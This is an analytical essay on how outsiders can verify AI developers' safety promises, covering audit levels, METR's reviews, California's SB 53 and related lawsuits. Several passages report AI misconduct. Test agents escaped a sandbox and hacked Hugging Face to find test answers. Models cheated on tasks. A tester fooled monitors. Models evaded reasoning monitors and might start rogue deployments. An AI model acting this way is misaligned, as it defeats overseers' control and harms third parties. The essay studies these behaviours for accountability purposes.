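In 2020, Miles Brundage, then a researcher at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors published a report on how AI developers could make claims that others could check. They recommended third-party audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of incidents, and technical aids such as audit trails and secure hardware. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, drew on the report to argue that outsiders have reason to doubt a review by a company's own staff, and that published results could ease the pressure to rush out an untested model.

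Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) developed the general idea into a detailed design in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, using non-public information, along with a comparison of the company's practice against relevant standards, including its own policies. They argue that publishing more can't replace such audits, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the important details confidential. For example, a full account of how a company thinks someone might use its model to make a chemical weapon would also help a person trying to make one. Most readers would also lack the expertise to interpret such details.

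As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and those given early access rarely had it for more than a few weeks. Some providers replaced the model under test with a weaker one when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Confidential contracts governed nearly all of this work. Several co-authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which may make them optimistic about what audits can do. But their point about confidential evidence doesn't depend on who makes it.

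### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" could mean three weeks of testing or a permanent inspection, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on a given audit. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; an organisation chart and some internal documents | most of what the company tells them |
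| AAL-2, moderate | months; $1 million or more | some of the model's internal workings, samples of test and training logs, records of computing use and of decisions, unredacted safety cases, staff in several departments | that the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | years; several million dollars a year | every model, including its weights, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
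| AAL-4, very high | continuous; several million dollars a year | all of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | that nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat |

In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In the sample for AAL-2, an auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it "followed" its release gate, the checks a model must pass before launch. Only the second conclusion covers whether the company did what it had promised, so AAL-2 seems to be the lowest level at which an audit could verify a decision promise.

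The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI mainly because it is feasible now. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first examples. AAL-1 audits would catch glaring failures, such as a safety filter that doesn't work, and most leading developers could presumably afford them. The authors want AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the front, because a problem missed there could do the most damage. A company might qualify, for instance, if it had built a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both dates.

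The biggest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to uncover deliberate fraud. An AAL-2 audit should therefore reassure someone who thinks that AI companies are careless, but not someone who thinks that they would falsify records. However, falsifying enough records to pass several months of interviews and log checks would probably require many employees to keep quiet.

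### Models that never leave the building

An audit of a public product can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a company's chatbot refuses every dangerous request, while its engineers use a stronger model that has no filters and can access the computers that train the next one. An auditor who tested only the chatbot would give it a good report and miss the company's most dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and want auditors to examine the whole company, including internal deployment. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run or internal system that the company did not mention to auditors.

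Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also try to sabotage its successor before any release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the timing of the break-in is a matter of fact, and the White House's 2023 testing commitments would not have applied, since they covered only public releases.

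### Reviewing a company against its own rules

A compliance review is narrower than a full audit because it checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews, but nobody had published practical guidance on how to do one. Homewood, who works at GovAI, and colleagues tried to provide some.

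The paper identifies no obvious candidate for reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR understand the models but had never done a compliance review. The paper therefore suggests that an accounting firm could lead the review and hire an evaluation organisation for the technical work.

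Reviewers could look at four kinds of evidence. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company plans to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as approval emails and internal reports, show whether it has followed those plans. Operational sources include staff interviews and meetings the reviewer attends. Technical sources include test results, system logs and the models themselves. Each kind gives the reviewer more confidence and exposes more of the company's secrets.

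The company then decides what to publish. It could say nothing, announce that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report with its plans for fixing any problems. It could also give governments and large customers more detail than the public. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could write the summary, to reduce bias. Readers might still suspect that the summary leaves out bad news, so they also suggest including an explanation of its context, methods and caveats.

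The paper combines these choices into three packages, which differ enormously in how much an outsider would learn from them. In the "minimalist" package, an accounting firm reads structural documents, grades the company against the framework's own loose wording, and the company announces that a review took place. Almost any company could pass, so the announcement would be very weak evidence that a company is careful. In the "comprehensive" package, accountants and technical experts examine all four kinds of evidence every year, the company publishes a summary, and it delays certain actions until it has fixed breaches in key areas. According to the paper, leading companies could manage the minimalist package or the one in between for their first review. That is probably realistic, but a company that chose the minimalist package could truthfully claim to have passed an independent review.

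### One promise, from the rule to the opinion

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the High level. A developer with the same rule might release a model on 1 June and state that it is below High for biological weapons. An auditor working at AAL-2 would check whether the developer kept its promise.

The auditor starts with the version of the framework in force on 1 June. The auditor then translates the promise into controls, which are specific steps that the company either took or didn't. Writing these down before seeing any results stops both sides from moving the standard later. For this promise, the controls might be that:

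1. the company ran every biology test in its plan on the released model, or on a version whose differences it recorded;
2. the testers used a copy without refusals, and gave it enough time and computing power to do its best work;
3. the internal safety panel saw all the results before advising on the release;
4. somebody with authority compared the results with the threshold in writing, and approved the release before it happened.

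The auditor next checks the test logs. The company's summary lists three runs of the main biology test, but its computing cluster's records show five. One of the missing runs crashed. The other, which finished on 29 May, gave the model ten times the budget and produced a much higher score. Such a gap is realistic. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold budget improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget tried. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR first measured GPT-5.4 as able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 once METR excluded the successes in which the model had cheated. The auditor therefore has to read what the model did as well as its scores, and repeat some of the tests.

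Auditors don't have time to check every record. Suppose a company has 40 relevant records, two of them are faulty, and the auditor picks 10 at random. The chance of missing both faulty records is (30/40) × (29/39), or about 56%. If the auditor picks 20, it falls to about 24%. An AAL-2 opinion therefore depends on the assumption that the unchecked records resemble the checked ones.

The breach appears in the sign-off record. The safety panel gave its advice on 28 May, the result came in on 29 May, and the chief executive approved the release on 30 May without the panel having seen the result. One employee remembers mentioning it to the chief executive in the corridor, but there is no note of the conversation. The company's published framework, system card and release all looked consistent, so no outsider could have found the problem by comparing them.

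The company gets a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records the company's answers. The published opinion gives the scope (one model and one threshold), the level of assurance, the findings and any redactions. It reports that the company ran its tests but approved the release without giving its panel all the results. The auditor may have to write that it could not determine whether the model had reached High, because the framework doesn't define how much help to an amateur is too much. The opinion names the version of the model it covers and lapses when the company makes a significant change.

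One actual review has come fairly close to this. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and much other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had Anthropic's judgement and little evidence to check it against. METR did not find a breach, though, and because it called the crossing only plausible, Anthropic may have been right.

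### What METR has been allowed to see

METR's access has grown quickly from a modest start. In August 2025 it tested GPT-5 before release and relied partly on an "assurance checklist", a set of questions that OpenAI answered about the model. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), but it was still trusting OpenAI to answer truthfully.

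By spring 2026, METR was reading confidential reports and disagreeing with them in public. Its May review of an Anthropic report on automated research concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) objected in particular that a staff survey about the use of AI was poor evidence of overall risk because of its small sample and framing. An outsider might have made the same criticism from a good public summary. METR's role also had important limits. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of the report.

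The most ambitious exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. They also shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered all four companies.

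METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the evidence for means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) added that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

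Some of this evidence could only have come from inside a company. One METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model and attacking the software that monitors for misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. A company could truthfully report that it monitors its agents without disclosing either finding.

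The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They had other protections, which METR openly disclosed. Before a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

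The most serious of these weaknesses is that a company could leave silently. If a fifth company had joined, seen a damning private report and left, the public report would have looked exactly the same. Readers can therefore learn something about the four companies that stayed, but nothing from the absence of any other. METR also set out to assess risk, not whether each company had followed its own framework, so its report supplies facts that a compliance review would need but is not itself a compliance review.

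METR lists a successor risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026. Its published result seems to be METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only Anthropic. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

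METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research. The central estimate is very close to the threshold in Anthropic's policy, a "dramatic acceleration" of roughly a doubling. If the two measure the same thing, the range is wide enough that Anthropic could be well short of its threshold or far beyond it. Six weeks of excellent access could not remove that uncertainty, and METR reported that Anthropic's own researchers shared it.

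Terms also varied within a few weeks. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review. They had agreed to the veto before the company changed its policy, and had seen only the internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto can distort the record even if a company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews that the company did not block.

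### How developers want outsiders to test

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on outside evaluation, but they focus on different problems. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is about making tests valid. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports: that a model has some ability, that a safeguard resists attack, or that one model outperforms another. It also asks them to report the tools and budget they gave the model, and to check whether the model cheated, refused, had seen the answers before, or underperformed on purpose.

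This advice is useful and often demanding. OpenAI gives the example of a test by Apollo Research, which led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 52% of cases, compared with none in the comparison condition. A report with only the scores would have been too reassuring. However, the playbook doesn't cover who may publish the results or what would make an evaluator independent.

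Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise, independence and deep access, and should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic hopes that evaluators will come to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does. Google DeepMind has disclosed less about its outside assessments. As of late 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that it often mentioned outside assessment without naming the assessors, so nobody could ask them what they had been allowed to do.

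### Embedded evaluators and other proposals

The idea that has advanced furthest is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei proposed that every frontier company host a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models and its finished products. He called this "the key step for verifiability" of any agreement to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

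Anthropic did not wait for its rivals. By mid-October it had given six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded team can notice things that no one thought to report, but another team may find it hard to repeat observations made by watching staff work.

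Somebody also needs to check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit standards body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The body would write standards for AI audits, subject to government approval, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, so that neither industry could take it over.

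The industry has begun to set standards but not to enforce them. METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers access, independence and transparency, including the disclosure of conflicts of interest. The forum's members can agree on good practice, but the forum would struggle to punish one of them and has no power over a developer that hires an evaluator from outside it.

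Rival developers could also test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They have the expertise, and each has a commercial reason to look hard for faults in the other's product. But each might go easy on the other if it expected the same treatment in return. No company is likely to show a competitor its training methods or decision records, so this arrangement works much better for testing models than for checking whether developers keep their commitments.

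### Who pays, who chooses and who can insist

Enron's financial auditors missed or tolerated a huge fraud at a client that paid them well, and Brundage and colleagues treat dependence on a few large clients as one of the main dangers for AI auditing. They suggest that insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay for audits instead, but don't yet recommend any of these because the evidence is limited. At AAL-3, they would forbid any payment from the audited company.

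METR already accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to models and computing credits. This removes the simplest conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to keep letting it in. It acknowledged that the need for good relationships affected the terms of its pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions. Changing who pays auditors would not remove this conflict unless companies also lost the power to refuse them access.

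The choice of auditor raises a similar problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, and that it has too few people for the job. The objection has force, but a strict rule would exclude many of the people able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of evaluation. As a compromise, they propose applying the strictest rules to the lead auditor and letting people with disclosed conflicts do limited technical tasks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's veto over Anthropic's choice of reviewer is another partial answer.

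Companies worry that auditors will leak confidential material, and other industries give them some reason to. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring auditors to work on site, on monitored equipment, and by giving each auditor access to only part of the material. The public, meanwhile, worries that a company will redact whatever embarrasses it. METR's right to say when important evidence has been redacted helps, because readers learn that evidence is missing and that an outsider has seen it. Readers still can't check that evidence themselves and have to trust METR's reading of it, though this is much better than trusting the company's.

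Auditors also can't make a company fix anything. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could promise in advance to delay certain releases if a reviewer finds it in breach, but the company would decide which areas counted and might accept only the findings it agreed with. Publishing findings gives an auditor some leverage, because the company can then ignore them only in public, but that doesn't establish that publication has changed any release. Amodei's comparison with banking is weakest here, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, whereas Anthropic can ask its auditors to. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there.

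## The case for legal duties to keep published promises

People who want legal duties argue that outsiders can check a promise only if somebody can force the company to hand over evidence and punish it for breaking its word. A state attorney general can subpoena the evidence, whereas a company can send away an auditor it invited.

This argument is too strong for promises to disclose. It applies much better to promises about procedures and decisions, because a company has the least reason to share its evidence when it has broken a promise.

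The threat of a penalty can also make a company's own statements better evidence. In the earlier example, 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would write in a system card that they had tested a model extensively. Suppose that a false statement could lead to a fine and a demand for the test logs, and that only 30% of careless companies would still risk making it. Careful companies would then be about 3.2 times as likely as careless ones to make the statement, up from about 1.06 times, and a reader who was 50% confident that the tests took place would become about 76% confident after reading it. This can work without an actual investigation, as long as companies believe that one is possible.

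### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 is the main American attempt to legally require AI developers to keep their published promises. The act, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

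A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The words "comply with" turn a voluntary document into one the state can enforce. The company still decides what to promise, but it has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal deployment. The act sets no thresholds of its own and doesn't require an outside audit.

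| Duty | Who owes it | Who sees the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| publish a framework and review it every year | large developers | everyone |
| follow the framework | large developers | the company, unless an employee reports it or the state investigates |
| publish summaries of risk assessments and their results with each new model | large developers (smaller ones publish only basic facts, such as intended uses) | everyone, apart from redactions |
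| make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | all frontier developers | everyone sees the statement, but the company usually holds whatever would disprove it |
| send summaries of risks from internal deployment, normally every three months | large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| report critical safety incidents within 15 days | all frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |

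(A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The deadline for an incident shrinks to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.)

The act's rule on redactions would help the state catch a breach. A company that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can compare the two long after a release. The rule on revisions is weaker. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give any warning beforehand. It could seemingly relax a rule on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and tell the public about the change on 30 March.

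The ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a company that reports a test result and later finds an error in the test. It also means the state may need internal messages to win a case, since a false statement alone doesn't show that the company lacked reasonable grounds for it.

Employees could supply such messages. The act forbids developers to silence or retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses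 it. But "covered employees" are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ethicist or policy adviser who learned of a broken promise might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act also protects disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, not to journalists.

Large developers that break these duties face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is the main limit on enforcement. Suppose a company could release a month early and earn an extra $20 million by skipping some tests, and the state had a 10% chance of finding out. The expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000. A company that still ran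 the tests would probably be motivated by conscience, publicity or fear of penalties for several violations rather than by the fine for one.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used published documents to allege that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the allegations concerned the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, with risk tiers from one to three. According to Forlini, none of the system cards for the three releases mentioned a tier or had a section matching any of the framework's four risk categories. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, said roughly that the law requires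 companies to follow the rules they have set.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fitted specific legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and rated Astra Critical for hacking.

That reply doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, states that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of the California law. OpenAI therefore has a legal duty to follow it. But its wording is less strict than the allegation suggests.

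OpenAI names four categories of risk: cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It gives tables of risk tiers for all of them except harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A system card that assigns no tier for manipulation therefore breaks no promise. For the other categories, OpenAI says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", a qualification it could cite in its legal defense. It promises to document the results of its assessments in a model report and to publish "details" in system cards or elsewhere, but it doesn't explicitly promise to publish a tier.

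The missing tier for hacking looks like a labelling fault. The description of the top tier closely matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, so anyone who reads both documents can work out roughly where OpenAI places Astra.

According to Midas, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for the loss-of-control category. In the newer framework, OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it made the assessment, and if it didn't make one, it seems not to have done what its framework describes.

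OpenAI could answer that other parts of its system cards are the summary, but the card for Astra lacks a judgement that a published tier would have supplied. In the card, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. It also reported that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning in adversarial tests, mostly when testers told them to. That finding bears directly on the framework, where a tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" by various methods, including that kind of monitoring. But a reader can't tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra evades detection reliably enough to be in tier 2.

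Midas therefore has a decent case on loss of control, a weak one on hacking and probably none on manipulation. Even if Midas clearly won, a published tier would show the public how OpenAI rated a model, but not what OpenAI then had to do. Forlini described each tier as carrying its own safeguards, but the framework attaches no particular safeguard to any tier. OpenAI promises measures that suit a model's capabilities "as appropriate".

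It was Midas's second dispute with OpenAI over wording. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Midas had accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI called Midas's reading wrong, but conceded that its own wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI had put this clarification in the model's safety report, so a reader who had only the framework before the release could not have known which rule applied.

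As of early December, neither allegation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. Midas can't take the matter to court itself, and the act doesn't require the attorney general to answer complaints from the public. A watchdog can therefore make a careful case that a company broke the law and never learn whether the state agrees.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the official investigations

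The attorney general did sue OpenAI, but over a different incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking tests on experimental models without the safeguards it puts on public ones. The agents (copies of the models working with tools and little supervision) escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers.

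The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the models had coordinated through message boards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

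SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The fourth definition might apply because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking, not their willingness to deceive it, but it is arguable whether escaping through a software flaw counts as deception. The public can't find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report, because the act exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated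 information.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, and not SB 53. (Since the first of these bans "unlawful" business practices in general, a breach of another law can support a claim under it.)

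The suit makes two claims, and only the second depends on OpenAI's promises. The first is a nuisance claim that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. The second is that OpenAI misled the public. Bonta alleges that the company gave assurances of strict control and constant oversight during its tests, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, which is hard to explain if its monitoring was constant. But these promises concerned how the company conducts its experiments, not what it releases, so even a complete victory for Bonta would leave the Midas allegations undecided.

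During the investigation, OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Anyone relying on the company's published account therefore missed about two-thirds of the cases. Comparing a framework with a system card could not have revealed this gap, which is the best evidence so far for the view that outsiders need legal power.

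The same investigation also shows how slowly subpoenas can work. By mid-November, according to the complaint, OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta as also accusing OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". METR's researcher at Anthropic had found ways around that company's monitors within weeks, without a subpoena. An auditor invited to work inside a company can learn more in a month than a prosecutor facing a reluctant one, although the prosecutor can continue after the company wants to stop.

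OpenAI disputes that it hides its problems. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a difficulty that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The claims against OpenAI are still allegations. If Bonta proves them, the court could order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, as well as pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total only $400,000, so the orders probably matter more than the fines unless the court counts many more violations.

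The federal inquiry is less directly about release promises. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners critical of the company, reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands (a kind of subpoena) for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The demands were part of a broader investigation into whether AI companies were putting consumers at risk. The commission could compare the companies' assurances with their conduct, but that isn't the same as asking whether either followed its own framework.

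### Other ways to enforce a promise

New York and Illinois have followed California. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed codifying California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 at the federal level. Laws in several states give more than one attorney general a reason to examine a company's conduct, but they don't necessarily solve the problem of loose wording, since a company could use the same loosely worded framework in every state.

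The European Union threatens much larger fines. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, even for developers that don't sign the code. The act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with SB 53's $1 million per violation. In its framework, OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for compliance with the code and promises a plan to put things right if it finds that it has not adhered to the code, but it makes no such promise for the California law.

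Consumer-deception law covers statements made outside any framework, such as in a blog post or an advertisement. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. But vague assurances are as hard to disprove in court as they are elsewhere, and a company can avoid this kind of liability by saying less.

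Securities law became relevant to Anthropic in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over materially false statements in a company's offering documents, and if the case survives the early stages, they can demand internal records. SB 53's penalties give private citizens no similar power. But securities law protects investors, so they would have to show that a false statement about safety testing mattered to the value of their shares. The company can also protect itself by warning them that it may fail to follow its policies.

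Another route is a contract with a regulator. In October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta dropped his opposition to OpenAI's restructuring in return for conditions set out in a memorandum. His *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the memorandum required OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to add, within a year, a director who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Anyone could check whether that condition was met. The memorandum also requires the foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, but compliance with that is open to dispute. The campaigners think that a few part-time directors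 can't do the job, but they have no numerical standard to cite.

The state duties might not last. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or, by its own terms, where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes another threat, a challenge by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, to a different California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. SpaceXAI argues that this law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Some legal experts worry that an appeals court could rule broadly enough to undo other disclosure laws. SB 53's duties to publish would be most at risk, while its ban on false statements would presumably be safer.

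### What a stronger law might contain

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal from a developer. He wants a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

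The waiting period would depend on embedded evaluators, because it would apply to internal deployment, where the public couldn't see a violation. The evaluators could see when engineers started using the model, and a statutory right to be there would stop the company from removing them just before that happened. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger". If the developer decided, it could avoid the wait by calling a big improvement a small one, much as the 2023 scope clause lets companies decide which models are more powerful overall.

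Amodei's plan also goes further than SB 53 by letting the government block a training run. Under SB 53, California can punish a company for breaking a rule that the company wrote. A government deciding whether to block a training run would have to judge the risk itself, and would need staff able to do so. If the staff were good, this would do more for safety than SB 53 does, but it would do little to show whether companies keep their promises, because a release after a government review would mostly be evidence about the reviewers' judgment.

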